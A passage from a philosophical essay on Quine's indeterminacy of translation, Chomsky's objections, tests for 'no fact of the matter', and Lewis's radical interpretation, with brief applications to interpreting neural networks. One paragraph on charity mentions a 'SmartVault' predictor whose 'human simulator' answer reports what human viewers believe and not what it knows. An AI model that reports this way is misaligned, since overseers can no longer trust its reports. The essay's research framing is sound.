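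It is much less clear that Quine gave Chomsky any reason to believe the claim. In the same passage, Quine says that linguistics is "of course" part of the theory of nature. But if a foreigner believes theory A and not theory B, that is a truth about nature, and a list of all such truths includes it. The list leaves the choice between them open only if there is no such truth, which is what Chomsky denied. Martin and Smith (1974) make this objection in *On the Nature and Relevance of Indeterminacy*, arguing that linguistics can be indeterminate relative to the whole truth about nature only if it falls outside the theory of nature. They think that by "nature" Quine meant what physics describes, and that dismissing linguistics on that ground would "simply register a physicalist bias".

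Quine can reply that he did mean physics and that the restriction is harmless. Bilgrami (1998), in *Comment on Rorty*, quotes Quine's later principle that there is "no mental difference without a physical difference". Most philosophers accept this principle, which is weaker than the claim that we could restate psychology in the vocabulary of physics.

But one can also use the principle against Quine. Fixing every particle in and under a mountain settles whether it is a volcano, even though "volcano" is not a term of physics. If beliefs are like volcanoes in this respect, fixing every particle in a speaker settles what the speaker believes. Quine has to show that beliefs are different, and supposing that all the particles are fixed doesn't show that. Chomsky would also have rejected the restriction to physics. On Hornstein's account, he thought that "physical" has had no general meaning since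 Newton introduced forces acting at a distance, and that people now use it as an honorific for whatever they understand reasonably well. *Meaning and Reference* (2006), a survey of Chomskian themes, describes linguists in this tradition as studying a naturally occurring phenomenon and expecting to connect their results with the core natural sciences eventually.

So "parallel but additional" clarifies Quine's claim but gives it little support. The support has to come from his view that a manual is correct if it fits speakers' observable behavior, and Chomsky's original objection was to making observable behavior the limit.

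Peterson's *Semantic Indeterminacy and Scientific Underdetermination* (1984) sets out further rounds of the debate, which have the same problem. Critics say that Quine's thesis is true but harmless, since it is only scientific underdetermination within linguistics. Quineans answer that facts make a scientific theory true or false, whether or not anyone can know them, but that there are no such facts about translation. The critics reply that there are, and that linguists study them. Quineans finally answer that linguistics is as suspect as translation because it is full of appeals to meanings, but this will persuade only people who already distrust meanings.

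Peterson thinks the critics should have compared translation with quantum mechanics instead. On the textbook interpretation, a particle with a definite momentum has no definite position, so physicists already accept that some factual-sounding questions have no answer. A critic who made this comparison would give up the claim that there is always a fact about what someone means, but the lack of a fact would no longer count against linguistics in particular.

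### Rorty on the phrase "fact of the matter"

Richard Rorty argued in 1972 that Quine's contrast should be dropped. Rorty (1997) recalls in *Davidson between Wittgenstein and Tarski* his complaint that Quine had never given "fact of the matter" a satisfactory sense. The contrast also seemed to conflict with Quine's best-known essay, *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), which attacked the division between statements true by virtue of meaning and statements true by virtue of fact. Quine ended that essay by calling physical objects convenient posits that differ from Homer's gods only in degree. Rorty thought that someone who had blurred that line could not then draw a sharp one between fields that have facts and fields that don't. For him, translation has facts in whatever sense physics does. One can describe the same stretch of space-time in atomic, biological or political terms, and Rorty saw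 these as different tools, like a screwdriver and a wrench, none closer to reality than the others.

Bilgrami replies that Quine's contrast requires only that a complete and correct assignment of physical states would still not select one manual, so it does not need any such ranking. He also thinks the phrase "no fact of the matter" is misleading, because reports of what people believe are often true. In his view, there are no mental objects for those reports to describe. Two manuals could then both be right, much as a Fahrenheit thermometer and a Celsius thermometer can both be right, an analogy he takes from the philosopher Donald Davidson.

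Comparing translation manuals to temperature scales makes indeterminacy easier to accept, but it also weakens the thesis. A report of 68 degrees Fahrenheit doesn't conflict with a report of 20 degrees Celsius, whereas Quine's two manuals were supposed to attribute theories that contradict each other. If the manuals differ only as temperature scales do, then translation isn't indeterminate.

### Whether meanings explain anything

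Martin and Smith give the most useful account of how physics and translation might differ. They reconstruct Quine's reasoning as an inference to the best explanation: if nobody could ever determine which manual is correct, perhaps that is because none is. But they point out that a correct manual might exist even if humans could never identify it. And if the inference were good, it would rule out atoms too, because by Quine's own account the evidence doesn't settle atomic theory either.

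They also deny that being "additional" is special to translation. Scientists build theories in layers, from everyday objects down to microscopic ones and then up again to chemistry, geology and economics. Even someone who knew all the truths about everyday objects would have to guess at the truths about microscopic ones, so microphysics adds its own uncertainty. Economics adds more, but nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about prices.

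Martin and Smith conclude that Quine's real objection to meanings was that they don't explain anything. He compared talk of ideas to the doctor in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. He made a related point about a cat that wants to get onto a particular roof. The wanting is a bodily state, but so many different bodily states would count as that want that no manageable anatomical description could cover them all. Martin and Smith take Quine to expect that neither such a mixed collection of states nor meanings will have a place in a causal account of behavior. That would be a good objection to meanings even if everybody agreed on a single translation manual.

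This diagnosis also fits absolute velocity, the only point on which the two Newtonian theories differed. Physicists today say that there is no such thing as absolute velocity, because no law needs it, not that one of the theories is true and nobody can find out which. They keep electrons, which explain a great deal. So in physics, too, the existence of rivals that fit the data sometimes counts toward the conclusion that there is no fact, namely when the rivals differ only in something that explains nothing. Chomsky's comparison with physics therefore doesn't establish that there is a fact about which of two translation manuals is correct unless the difference between them explains something, as electrons do and absolute velocity does not.

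Critics of Quine can accept this as a fair test. Yoes reports the common complaint that scientists introduce theoretical terms all the time, so we should be able to treat "meaning" and "synonymous" as theoretical terms and judge them by their results. Martin and Smith likewise advise defenders of linguistics to stop arguing that its theories are uniquely determined and instead collect evidence for particular mental structures.

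Their example is a 1965 study by Jerry Fodor and Thomas Bever. Listeners heard a click during a recorded sentence and then reported where it had come. They tended to place it closer to a major boundary between phrases than it was, which suggests that they were dividing the sentence into phrases as they listened. This is evidence for a structure in the listener that nobody would find by asking which sentences the listener accepts. However, it concerns phrases, not what words refer to. Deciding between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" would require an experiment whose result depends on which of them is right, and it is hard to say what that experiment would be.

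### If both physical theories are true

Quine's contrast also requires a fact about which of two rival physical theories is true, but he was inconsistent on this. He sometimes held that only one of two theories like A and B is true. At other times he held that both are, because an empiricist has trouble saying what could be wrong with a theory that gets every possible observation right. To remove the contradiction between the theories, he suggested taking a term that appears in their conflicting claims and spelling it differently in one theory, so that they become descriptions of the same world in different words.

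If both theories are true, physicists choosing between them are in the same position as linguists choosing between manuals, because nothing makes one choice right and the other wrong, and Chomsky's parity holds. If only one is true, there is a truth in physics that no possible observation could establish, and it is hard to see why there couldn't also be a truth about meaning that no possible observation of speech could establish.

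The American philosopher Charles Peirce avoided the problem by holding that two theories have the same meaning if they lead people to expect the same experiences. On his view, they are one theory in two notations. Martin and Smith explain that Quine could not say this because he thought the two theories were logically incompatible.

Bilgrami thinks the contrast survives even if there are no such pairs of physical theories, because the physics we have would still leave translation open. That seems right, but without such pairs Quine would lose his example of the foreign physicist, which was his main reason to expect that two conflicting theories could fit the same person.

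### What would settle the dispute

To answer Chomsky, Quine needs two manuals that fit both everything a speaker is disposed to say and the best psychology of the speaker, including whatever innate structures Chomsky's successors discover, yet give conflicting translations of whole sentences. He also needs a reason to think that no further difference in the speaker could make one of them correct. Rouse (1991) credits Paul Roth with showing that indeterminacy follows from the role of a shared environment in language learning and the fact that evidence bears on sentences only in groups. A defender of Chomsky would ask again whether a learner's limited evidence puts any limit on what the learner acquires.

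Chomsky needs a structure in the speaker that fits one manual and not the other, and that helps to explain something, such as how the speaker learned the language or why the speaker draws one conclusion and not another. Refuting behaviorism isn't enough, because, as *Vocabulary Matters* points out, even someone in the 1960s who believed in inner mental processes might have worried that linguistics had no objective subject matter. Finding some difference between the brains of two people who use different manuals isn't enough either, because Quine had already allowed for that in the case of the two bilinguals.

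Researchers studying a neural network don't have to limit their evidence to behavior. They can record every activation and change any of them to see what happens to the output. If Chomsky was right that limited evidence was the only problem, that evidence should be enough to single out one mapping between the network's variables and human concepts. If several mappings remain and explain the network's behavior equally well, Quine's problem did not come from behaviorism alone.

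## A test for "no fact of the matter"

Rorty complained that Quine had never given "fact of the matter" a satisfactory sense. Quine later defined it in terms of physics, holding that nothing happens without some redistribution of microphysical states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with temperature. The average kinetic energy of a gas's molecules fully determines how hot the gas is. Quine thought that if the physical facts don't settle a question, nothing else can.

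In *Essays on indeterminacy* (2013) and later work, Taylor argues that Quine could not define a question with no fact of the matter as one whose answers are neither true nor false, though this definition may seem easier. For Quine, to call a sentence true is just to accept it as part of one's own theory of the world. Linguists who have adopted a translation manual accept what it says, just as chemists accept that there are molecules, so the definition would not distinguish translation from chemistry.

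Quine relied instead on *physical equivalence*. Two accounts are physically equivalent if they are compatible with exactly the same arrangements of fundamental physical states. For Quine, when two physically equivalent accounts conflict, there is no fact of the matter about which is correct.

### Same evidence, same physics, same account

In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore uses physical equivalence to place Quine's two cases on one scale. Accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence. Physical equivalence is stricter than this, and being the same account is stricter still:

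same account → physically equivalent → empirically equivalent

Quine holds that two accounts can be empirically equivalent without being physically equivalent, in which case the choice between them is merely underdetermined. He also holds that two accounts can be physically equivalent without being the same account, and that if they conflict, the choice between them is indeterminate.

Bostrom describes an example of the first kind from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. In one theory, space is a finite ball, and bodies shrink as they approach its edge. In the other, space is infinite and bodies keep their size. With the right details, both theories fit every sensation that anyone will ever have, but only the finite space has a center. On Quine's view, the theories still describe different physical worlds, and at most one of them describes ours.

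The standard example of the second kind is two accounts of what a foreigner's words refer to. Moore adds that Quine also included some very abstract mathematical questions, because nothing that happens in the world bears on them.

Jacinto and Belastegui (2023) draw a similar three-way distinction, and note that "Cambridge is north of New York" and "New York is south of Cambridge" arguably differ in meaning although they are true in the same circumstances. This difference is harmless because nobody has to choose between the two sentences. Quine needs conflicting accounts, where some sentence is true according to one and false according to the other.

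Moore also warns against saying that there are no facts about what words refer to. Suppose a foreign word denotes rabbits. If its speakers had used it for horses, it would not have denoted rabbits, so what it denotes depends on how they use it. Quine denies only that there is a fact to settle the choice between this account and a rival that fits everything just as well. The definition therefore applies to pairs of accounts, and "translation is indeterminate" means that there are pairs of translation manuals with no fact to settle the choice between them.

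Taylor points out that physics passes the test almost automatically, because two theories that disagree about the fundamental physical states can't both be compatible with the actual states. This gives Quine the contrast with physics that Chomsky denied, but he gets it rather easily, since he has measured every subject by its relation to physics. The argument also assumes that only one of two such theories is true, which Quine did not always hold.

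### Two manuals in three worlds

Let *W* be the set of all possible arrangements of physical states, and let @ be the actual arrangement. Let *C*(*T*) be the set of arrangements compatible with a translation manual *T*. Taylor distinguishes two claims Quine might make about conflicting manuals *T*₁ and *T*₂.

Strong condition: *C*(*T*₁) = *C*(*T*₂)

Weak condition: @ is in both *C*(*T*₁) and *C*(*T*₂)

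The strong condition, physical equivalence, requires the manuals to succeed or fail together in every possible physical world. The weak condition requires only that both succeed in ours.

The two manuals for "gavagai" show how these can come apart. Recall that "zik" means "is the same as" in Manual 1 and "is a stage of the same animal as" in Manual 2. Suppose that people actually use "zik" only to compare animals, and that both manuals translate number words in the usual way. (This is a toy language, so we can ignore the rest of it.)

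| World | Manual 1 | Manual 2 |
|---|---|---|
| @: people use "zik" only of animals | fits | fits |
| *w*₁: people also accept "Seven is zik three plus four" | fits | does not fit |
| *w*₂: people say "gavagai" of horses and never of rabbits | does not fit | does not fit |

Manual 1 translates people in *w*₁ as saying that seven is the same as three plus four. Manual 2 translates them as saying that seven is a stage of the same animal as three plus four, which nobody would accept. Among these worlds, *C*(*T*₁) therefore contains @ and *w*₁, while *C*(*T*₂) contains only @, so the weak condition holds but the strong one fails.

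Taylor first objects that Quine's arguments establish only the weak condition, even if we grant all their premises. Quine argued that several manuals fit everything speakers are disposed to say, and that nothing else in nature bears on whether a manual is correct. If so, several manuals fit the actual physical facts. But it doesn't follow that the same manuals would either all fit the facts or all fail to fit them if people spoke differently.

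One might object that people in *w*₁ speak a different language, so what they say is irrelevant to translating the actual one. Taylor replies that the definition itself refers to other worlds, so if those worlds are irrelevant, the definition is too strong.

A defender of Manual 2 could also patch it so that "zik" means "is the same as" between numbers. Enough patches might produce two manuals that meet the strong condition, but Quine gave no argument that they would. Proxy functions do seem to help, although Taylor thinks they don't. "Fido is asleep" and its counterpart about the complement of Fido are true in exactly the same circumstances, so the two interpretations should fit or fail together whatever people say. But they never disagree about whether Fido is asleep, so they would meet the strong condition only for reference, where it matters less.

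The example of a heap shows that the strong condition is too demanding. Suppose "heap" has no sharp boundary and a pile has forty grains. Both "This pile is a heap" and "This pile is not a heap" are then compatible with the facts. If the pile had a million grains, only the first would be compatible, so the two descriptions are not physically equivalent. Quine's definition therefore implies that there is a fact about whether the forty grains are a heap, which contradicts what we supposed.

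Taylor mentions the obvious repair, which is to look only at the actual world, @. There is then no fact of the matter between *T*₁ and *T*₂ if both are compatible with @ or neither is. For example, neither is compatible if one manual translates "gavagai" as "horse" and the other translates it as "tree". Both are wrong, so nothing makes one right and the other wrong. To show that translation is indeterminate, one needs two conflicting manuals that are both compatible with @. Most commentators had already read Quine that way, so this criticism undermines his definition but not his thesis.

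### Physicalism as a claim and as a definition

Taylor's other criticism still applies after the repair. Quine needs physicalism, the view that the physical facts settle all the others, to get from "both manuals fit the physical facts" to "no fact makes one of them right". Otherwise a critic could reply that facts about meaning are a separate kind of fact, which the physical facts don't settle.

Quine used nearly the same words to state his physicalism and to explain "fact of the matter". He held that there is no difference in matters of fact without a difference in physical states. If this defines "fact", it means only that there is no physical difference without a physical difference, which someone who believes in irreducible meanings can accept. If it is a substantive claim about facts, "fact" must already mean something else, and Quine still has to explain what. Taylor concludes that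 Quine must give up either the definition or the physicalism.

Moore notices the same feature and is less troubled by it. On Moore's reading, physics, for Quine, is whichever science identifies the states whose redistribution makes up everything that happens. If immaterial souls existed and did things, physicists would have to recognize their states. This makes physicalism hard to deny but less useful to Quine, because a critic can say that meaning depends on states that physicists have not yet recognized. Moore lists this reply among the ways of resisting indeterminacy.

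The best-known treatment of these questions is Friedman's *Physicalism and the indeterminacy of translation* (1975). According to Grigoriev's *Meaning as Hypothesis*, Friedman divided Quine's thesis into the claim that translators can't know which manual is right and the claim that there is no right manual to find. Grigoriev argues that limiting the evidence to behavior supports only the first claim. Friedman, like Chomsky and Rorty, thought Quine's commitment to behaviorism and physicalism led him to attack linguistics as a science. Friedman also rejected the argument that whatever fixes meaning must be accessible to a child learning the language.

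Quine replied that behaviorism, not physicalism, was crucial to his thesis. He even thought the thesis would survive "the rankest mentalistic ontology". This is puzzling if "no fact of the matter" is about physical states. Gaudet (2003), in *The Asymmetry Between Quine's Indeterminacy of Translation Thesis and Underdetermination of Theory*, accepts both that the notion of a fact of the matter is physicalistic and that Quine's decisive arguments for indeterminacy come from behaviorism.

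Quine's physicalism and behaviorism fit together if the first determines what counts as a fact and the second determines which facts can count against a translation manual, namely speakers' dispositions to speak. Adding souls to the world would add facts, but they wouldn't rule out any manual if only dispositions to speak can count against one. So Quine was right that his thesis doesn't depend on a world made only of particles, though it does depend on the restriction to behavior, which Chomsky attacked.

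### Does the test bring back truth by meaning?

Moore argues that anyone who separates indeterminacy from underdetermination, as Quine did, has to accept the division between *analytic* and *synthetic* sentences, which Quine had attacked in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. Analytic sentences, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", are true by virtue of meaning alone, and all other true sentences are synthetic.

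Let *I*₁ and *I*₂ be conflicting accounts that are physically equivalent, and suppose we have adopted *I*₁ because it is simpler. Consider the sentence "If *I*₂, then *I*₁".

1. We accept this sentence, because we accept *I*₁.
2. To reject it, someone would have to accept *I*₂ and deny *I*₁.
3. That person would not disagree with us about any fact, since the two accounts fit the same physical states.
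4. Whether a sentence is true depends only on what it means and what the facts are, as Quine agreed.
5. So the other person must mean something different by the sentence.

Defenders of the analytic-synthetic distinction call a sentence analytic if nobody can reject it without changing its meaning. Rival physical theories don't lead to such sentences. Someone who thinks space has a center disagrees about the world with someone who thinks it has none, even if no evidence could decide between them.

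"If *I*₂, then *I*₁" is an artificial sentence, so Moore looks for a general definition. An *evaluation* assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence of our language. Moore calls a true sentence analytic if every evaluation that makes it false is physically equivalent to some evaluation that makes it true.

Suppose an evaluation makes "All bachelors are unmarried" false by tying "bachelor" to misogyny, so that a few misogynistic husbands count as bachelors. We can describe the same men just as well while keeping the sentence true, by denying that all misogynists are bachelors. By contrast, "All bachelors are less than ten feet tall" is false in a story where space has a strange geometry and bodies swell as they move away from the center of the earth, so that bachelors in airplanes are over ten feet tall. We can't keep those bachelors under ten feet without giving up some of the geometry, and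 then we are describing a different physical world. Moore claims that asking whether a sentence meets the definition is the same as asking whether it is analytic, but doesn't claim to know that these two sentences are classified correctly.

Quine thought that people can give up any sentence if they change enough others, so simpler definitions fail. It would be too strict to require that everyone who rejects an analytic sentence get all the facts right, since someone might reject it and also be wrong about geometry. It would be too lenient to require only that someone could reject it and still get all the facts right, since that may be possible for every sentence with enough changes elsewhere.

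Moore's definition works only if physical equivalence lies strictly between empirical equivalence and identity. If we replace "physically equivalent" with "empirically equivalent", every true sentence becomes analytic on Quine's view of evidence, and if we replace it with "identical", no true sentence does. So the definition separates analytic truths from other truths only if Quine's own distinction is a good one.

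A Quinean could reply that choosing a manual is a practical matter, like choosing which side of the road to drive on. Then *I*₁ isn't true, and neither is any sentence that we accept only because we adopted it. Moore answers that this leaves a sharp line between acceptable sentences that we can't reject without a change of meaning and those that we can, and that Quine should dislike that line just as much.

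A Quinean seems better off saying that both distinctions are matters of degree. As Soames explains in *The Place of Quine* (2023), Quine always accepted a continuum from sentences we would readily revise to sentences we would give up only as a last resort, with the supposedly analytic ones mostly among those we would give up last. Moore finds some evidence that Quine was tempted to treat indeterminacy this way too, but doubts that Quine would have admitted that his belief in indeterminacy was no clearer than Kant's belief that arithmetic is synthetic.

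Quine might well have disliked admitting this, but it is a weak objection. Moore's definition is only as precise as the idea of an account being compatible with a physical state, which Quine never made very precise.

### How much indeterminacy

Bostrom also concludes that indeterminacy comes in degrees, but starts from the notion of meaning. If a foreign sentence means the same as each of two English sentences, the two English sentences should mean the same as each other. Two correct manuals whose translations are not equivalent break this rule. Bostrom therefore takes Quine to claim that our notion of meaning is inconsistent, and a notion can be more or less inconsistent.

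Cases of conflicting translation can vary in which sentences are affected and in how much we would have to change the notion of meaning to make it consistent again. The conflicts might affect only obscure sentences in philosophy and psychology, highly theoretical sentences generally, or ordinary remarks as well. If we only had to treat a few expressions as ambiguous in unexpected ways, Bostrom would say that there was no real indeterminacy and that we had been slightly confused about "meaning". Quine proposed making meaning relative to a translation manual, a change so large that Bostrom would call the result a different concept. There is no exact point at which a notion becomes too confused to count as a notion.

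A Quinean can answer that the test still gives a yes or no for each pair of manuals. If two conflicting manuals both fit all the facts, then the facts don't determine one correct manual, however few sentences the two disagree about. A Quinean can add that the disagreement is unlikely to stay small, because how we translate one sentence affects how we can translate others. Bostrom accepts that this makes indeterminacy appear to come in blocks, but doesn't think it rules out degrees of indeterminacy.

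Both can be right, because Bostrom measures how much the surviving manuals differ, while the test checks only whether more than one survives. The amount of difference is often more important to someone who wants to know what a speaker or a predictor believes. Two manuals that differ only over a few sentences of metaphysics would still give the same location for the diamond.

### Running the test

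With Taylor's repair, the definition becomes a procedure that someone could in principle carry out:

1. List the candidate accounts, and check that they really conflict.
2. Fix all the physical facts, including those that nobody will ever discover.
3. Cross out every account that is incompatible with those facts.
4. See how many are left.

If the evidence fitted several accounts but only one is left, the choice was merely underdetermined. If more than one is left, there is no fact of the matter about which is correct. If none is left, either the list of accounts was too short or the question rests on a mistake.

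The list for the shopper's bill has six combinations of fruit. The physical facts include where every apple and orange went, so we cross out five. The list for the forty grains has "heap" and "not a heap". Most people who trace vagueness to language would leave both. Williamson would cross one out, because he thinks the facts we have fixed about how people use the word settle the answer. He and his opponents start with the same list and facts but disagree about step 3.

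The same is true of Quine and Chomsky. Quine would cross out a translation manual only if it conflicted with what speakers are disposed to say, while Chomsky would also cross out a manual that conflicted with the structures in the speakers' minds. Fixing more facts doesn't settle their disagreement, because even a complete description of the particles doesn't include a rule for deciding when a manual is compatible with it. Step 2 is comparatively easy for a neural network because researchers can read every weight, but the same problem remains at step 3.

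The test therefore depends on what counts as compatible, and some answers make it nearly worthless. Suppose we rule out a manual only if we could deduce from the physical description, by reasoning alone, that it is wrong. A great many manuals will survive, because the vocabulary of physics doesn't include "means", but it doesn't include "own" or "car" either. Byrne (2023), in *Soames on Quine and Davidson*, discusses Soames's example "I own a blue car", which nobody knows how to deduce from ideal physics. By this deductive standard, there would be no fact about who owns a car, or about almost anything else outside fundamental physics.

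Suppose instead that we rule out a translation manual if it could not be correct in any world physically just like ours. By this standard there are still facts about cars and volcanoes, but there may also be facts about meanings, and Quine has no obvious reason to think that rival manuals would remain. Soames argues that the case for indeterminacy looks strong only to people who shift from one standard to the other.

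Byrne thinks this shows Quine was relying on the narrower argument from behavior all along, and that some version of it may still work. The premise would be that translation depends on how people *use* words. Critics will say that "use" leaves out too much if it covers only observable behavior, but including the use of "rabbit" to refer to rabbits would assume the answer. Byrne suggests looking for a definition between these two, and cites the philosopher Vann McGee, who counts even a word's role in silent thought as part of its use and still finds a plausible case for indeterminacy.

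Bostrom describes a set of translation manuals by Gerald Massey. In one of them, speakers are lying whenever an ordinary manual would have them telling the truth. Massey claimed that this manual is correct. Bostrom would reject it because it is extremely unlikely that everyone in a community constantly lies to everyone else. He is surely right, but his reason depends on psychology and on what we ordinarily mean by "lying", so a standard that excludes the manual for this reason relies on more than patterns of assent and dissent.

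## Proposals for what makes one translation correct

Several philosophers have tried to state the full rule for eliminating translations, which Quine and Chomsky disagreed about. We can treat each proposal as a function *S* that takes a set *P* of physical facts about a speaker and returns *S*(*P*), the set of interpretations that are correct given those facts. If *S*(*P*) contains conflicting interpretations, there is no fact about which of them is right.

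### Solving for Karl

The philosopher David Lewis posed almost exactly this problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He let *P* be the whole truth about a man called Karl as a physical system, including the charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. The task is to work out from *P* what Karl believes, what he desires, and the conditions under which his sentences are true. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts determine these things, not how anyone could discover them in practice. Like Quine, he assumed that there is no mental difference without a physical one.

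His rule consists of six constraints that he drew from common sense about people. According to the *rationalization* principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. More precisely, whatever he does should have the highest expected utility of his options, where expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable he thinks each one is. According to the principle of *charity*, Karl should believe and want what he ought to, by our own standards.

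Rationalization by itself only weakly constrains how we interpret an agent. Suppose Karl takes an umbrella. Carrying it has a disutility of 1 for him, getting wet has a disutility of *d*, and he gives rain probability *p*. Taking the umbrella is the better choice if *pd* > 1. This is true if he expects rain and mildly dislikes getting wet (*p* = 0.8, *d* = 2), but also if he thinks rain is unlikely and hates getting wet (*p* = 0.1, *d* = 20). If the sky has been black all morning, charity favors the first interpretation, because we would have expected rain in his place.

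Lewis saw that requiring Karl to agree with us would be unfair, since Karl's evidence may differ from ours. Lewis's improved version of charity instead requires a single way of learning from experience that leads from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we ascribe to him. In the SmartVault, charity that meant agreeing with the people who watch the video would favor saying that the predictor believes the diamond is safe whenever they do, which is the human simulator's answer. The improved version needn't favor that answer if the predictor has learned from far more footage than the viewers have.

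The other four constraints concern language. For example, if "Ionlay!" in Karl's language is true when a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when no lion is there, and should expect the same of the people he talks to. The rules that give his sentences their meanings should be finite and reasonably simple. His beliefs should be the same whether we express them in his language or in ours, and should normally show in what he is disposed to say.

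Lewis preferred to determine Karl's beliefs and desires first, treating his speech as another kind of behavior, and then assign meanings to his sentences. This order suits a predictor, which outputs video and may have no language to translate.

Lewis would not accept that two interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or when his sentences are true. He wrote that if you proved that the known constraints allow this, "you will have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints". He did grant that the truth conditions of whole sentences don't settle what the individual words mean. He also granted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies all the constraints perfectly and several compromises do about equally well, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief.

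Lewis called this statement a "Credo", which seems right because it isn't an argument. Someone who holds it can respond to any pair of rival manuals by promising that a further constraint will rule one out.

In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) conceded more. He held that the correct interpretation of Karl comes from whichever scheme works best for Karl's kind as a whole. He compared a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state amounts to having the number 6099241494 in register 17 because of the role that state plays in normal 58Cs. Even a defective 58C in that state therefore has that number in that register. If several schemes tie for best and yield conflicting interpretations, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to that extent. They may also be indeterminate if it is unclear what his kind is.

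That second problem could be worse for neural networks than for people. A network's kind might include only exact copies of it, or also the networks that the same training would have produced from other random starting points. The same state could play different roles in the two groups.

### Preferring natural properties

Lewis proposed his best-known extra constraint in response to an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam had popularized. Williams (2007), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, explains the argument with a proxy function that swaps only two objects, so that "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. The meanings of predicates such as "runs" change to match, so every true sentence stays true. If a correct interpretation only has to make the right sentences true, the swapped one is as good as the ordinary one.

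In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983) and "Putnam's Paradox" (1984), Lewis replied that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a correct interpretation assigns the more natural ones where it can. The perfectly natural properties are those that would appear in a finished fundamental physics. Other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Being green, for instance, is more natural than being "grue", which means green before a certain date and blue afterward. On this view, *S* returns the interpretation that best balances naturalness and fit with what speakers say.

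This defeats the swap of Billy and the Taj Mahal, at least as it stands. A definition of the property that "runs" now stands for has to define running and then add the swap, so it is longer. Williams shows that Lewis had independent grounds for the constraint, because he already used the same idea to explain what makes something a law of nature. For example, a supposed law about what atoms would do above the speed of light fits every event that happens, since no atom goes that fast. Lewis would leave it out of the true theory because it complicates the theory without predicting anything.

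But Williams then describes worlds in which the preference for natural properties selects a bizarre interpretation. Williams uses a version of Lewis's view on which an interpretation has to make true all the platitudes a community takes for granted, and assumes that those platitudes don't require infinitely many things to exist. The logician Leon Henkin showed how to construct, for any consistent set of sentences, an interpretation that makes them all true. We can build it out of any objects, as long as there are the right number of them.

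A theory with only two sentences, "Something is a dog" and "Something is not a dog", can be made true using only numbers. We first introduce a name for an example of each, "Fido" for the dog and "Betsy" for the other thing. We then let "Fido" refer to 0, "Betsy" refer to 1, and "dog" be true of 0 and nothing else.

The same method works for all of a community's platitudes. If *n* objects are enough, we can use the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 and list which of them each predicate is true of. The list would be enormous but finite. Williams measures its length by the number of logical connectives it contains, such as "and" and "or", which we can call *m*.

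The ordinary interpretation, on which "human" is true of humans, also takes a long time to state, because Lewis requires us to define being human in terms of fundamental physics. The further down the fundamental level is, the longer the definition. Imagine a series of worlds that are just like ours from the quarks up. In the first, quarks consist of smaller particles; in the second, those particles consist of still smaller ones, and so on. Each new layer makes the definition of "human" longer, but the list of numbers stays the same, because people in all these worlds accept the same platitudes. Eventually the ordinary interpretation needs more than *m* connectives, and the one that uses numbers ranks above it.

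In such a world, which Williams calls Pythagorean, people talk and behave just as we do, but their names for each other don't refer to people. The numerical interpretation is better than any sensible one, though it may not be the best of all. Williams adds that we have no good reason to think our own world isn't Pythagorean. So Lewis's constraint may reduce *S*(*P*) to one interpretation and still get the wrong one. The earlier reply about Billy doesn't help, because the numerical interpretation isn't a permuted version of the ordinary one, as Drobňák (2022) points out in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*.

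One way to defend Lewis is to count being human as perfectly natural in its own right, so that extra layers of particles make no difference. Williams considers this an extravagant thing to believe about the world just to save a theory of meaning. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011) discusses a response called "macronaturalism" and two alternatives. A defender could also require an interpretation to do more than make platitudes true. Lewis had a second version of his view, based on conventions about when to utter which sentences, and Williams leaves open whether a similar problem arises for it.

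Philosophers also dispute whether Lewis held the view under attack. Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* describes an orthodox reading on which a predicate means the most natural property that roughly fits its use, and reports Wolfgang Schwarz's argument that this reading misinterprets Lewis. Even if Schwarz is right, the example gives reason to doubt that a general preference for simple interpretations will select the sensible one.

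### How speakers combine words

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the British philosopher Gareth Evans required more than simplicity. He distinguished a translation manual, which only has to work, from a theory of meaning, which should explain how people who have learned a limited number of words can understand new combinations of them. *P* is still what speakers are disposed to say, but the rule now assigns to each word whatever best explains its contribution to all the sentences that contain it.

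To see how this affects "gavagai", suppose that "blan" (another invented word) seems to mean "white", and that speakers accept "blan gavagai" when they see a white rabbit but not when they see a brown rabbit with a white tail. This is easy to explain if "gavagai" is true of rabbits. If it is true of undetached rabbit parts, speakers should accept the phrase both times, because the tail is a white rabbit part. A defender of the second translation could reinterpret "blan" as "part of a white animal". But speakers also call clouds and stones "blan", so the new translation needs a further clause for those. And to use "blan gavagai" correctly, speakers still have to notice where one rabbit ends and the next begins, as we would expect if they were talking about rabbits.

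Evans therefore offered the kind of reason Chomsky's side needed, a difference between two manuals that helps explain what speakers do. It is less clear that his constraint leaves only one interpretation. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, finds that the literature gives little detail about such counterexamples or about how to patch the rival translations. Evans's constraint also applies mainly to single words. Two theories of meaning could each explain how speakers combine words and still disagree about whole sentences, as the two manuals for the Newtonian physicist do.

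Causal and historical accounts of reference start from the causal links between words and things. On the historical account that Saul Kripke made famous, a name refers to whatever its first users gave it to, and later speakers inherit the referent by learning the name from earlier ones. Causal accounts seem to exclude numbers as referents, because numbers don't cause anything, and Williams agrees that permutation arguments fail against a causal theory. But whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "gavagai", so does a stage of the rabbit, and so do some of its parts, so Williams accepts that Quine's original examples may still be a threat. Causal accounts also work better for names and simple predicates than for words like "very", so they may not give a complete interpretation.

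### Accepting more than one interpretation

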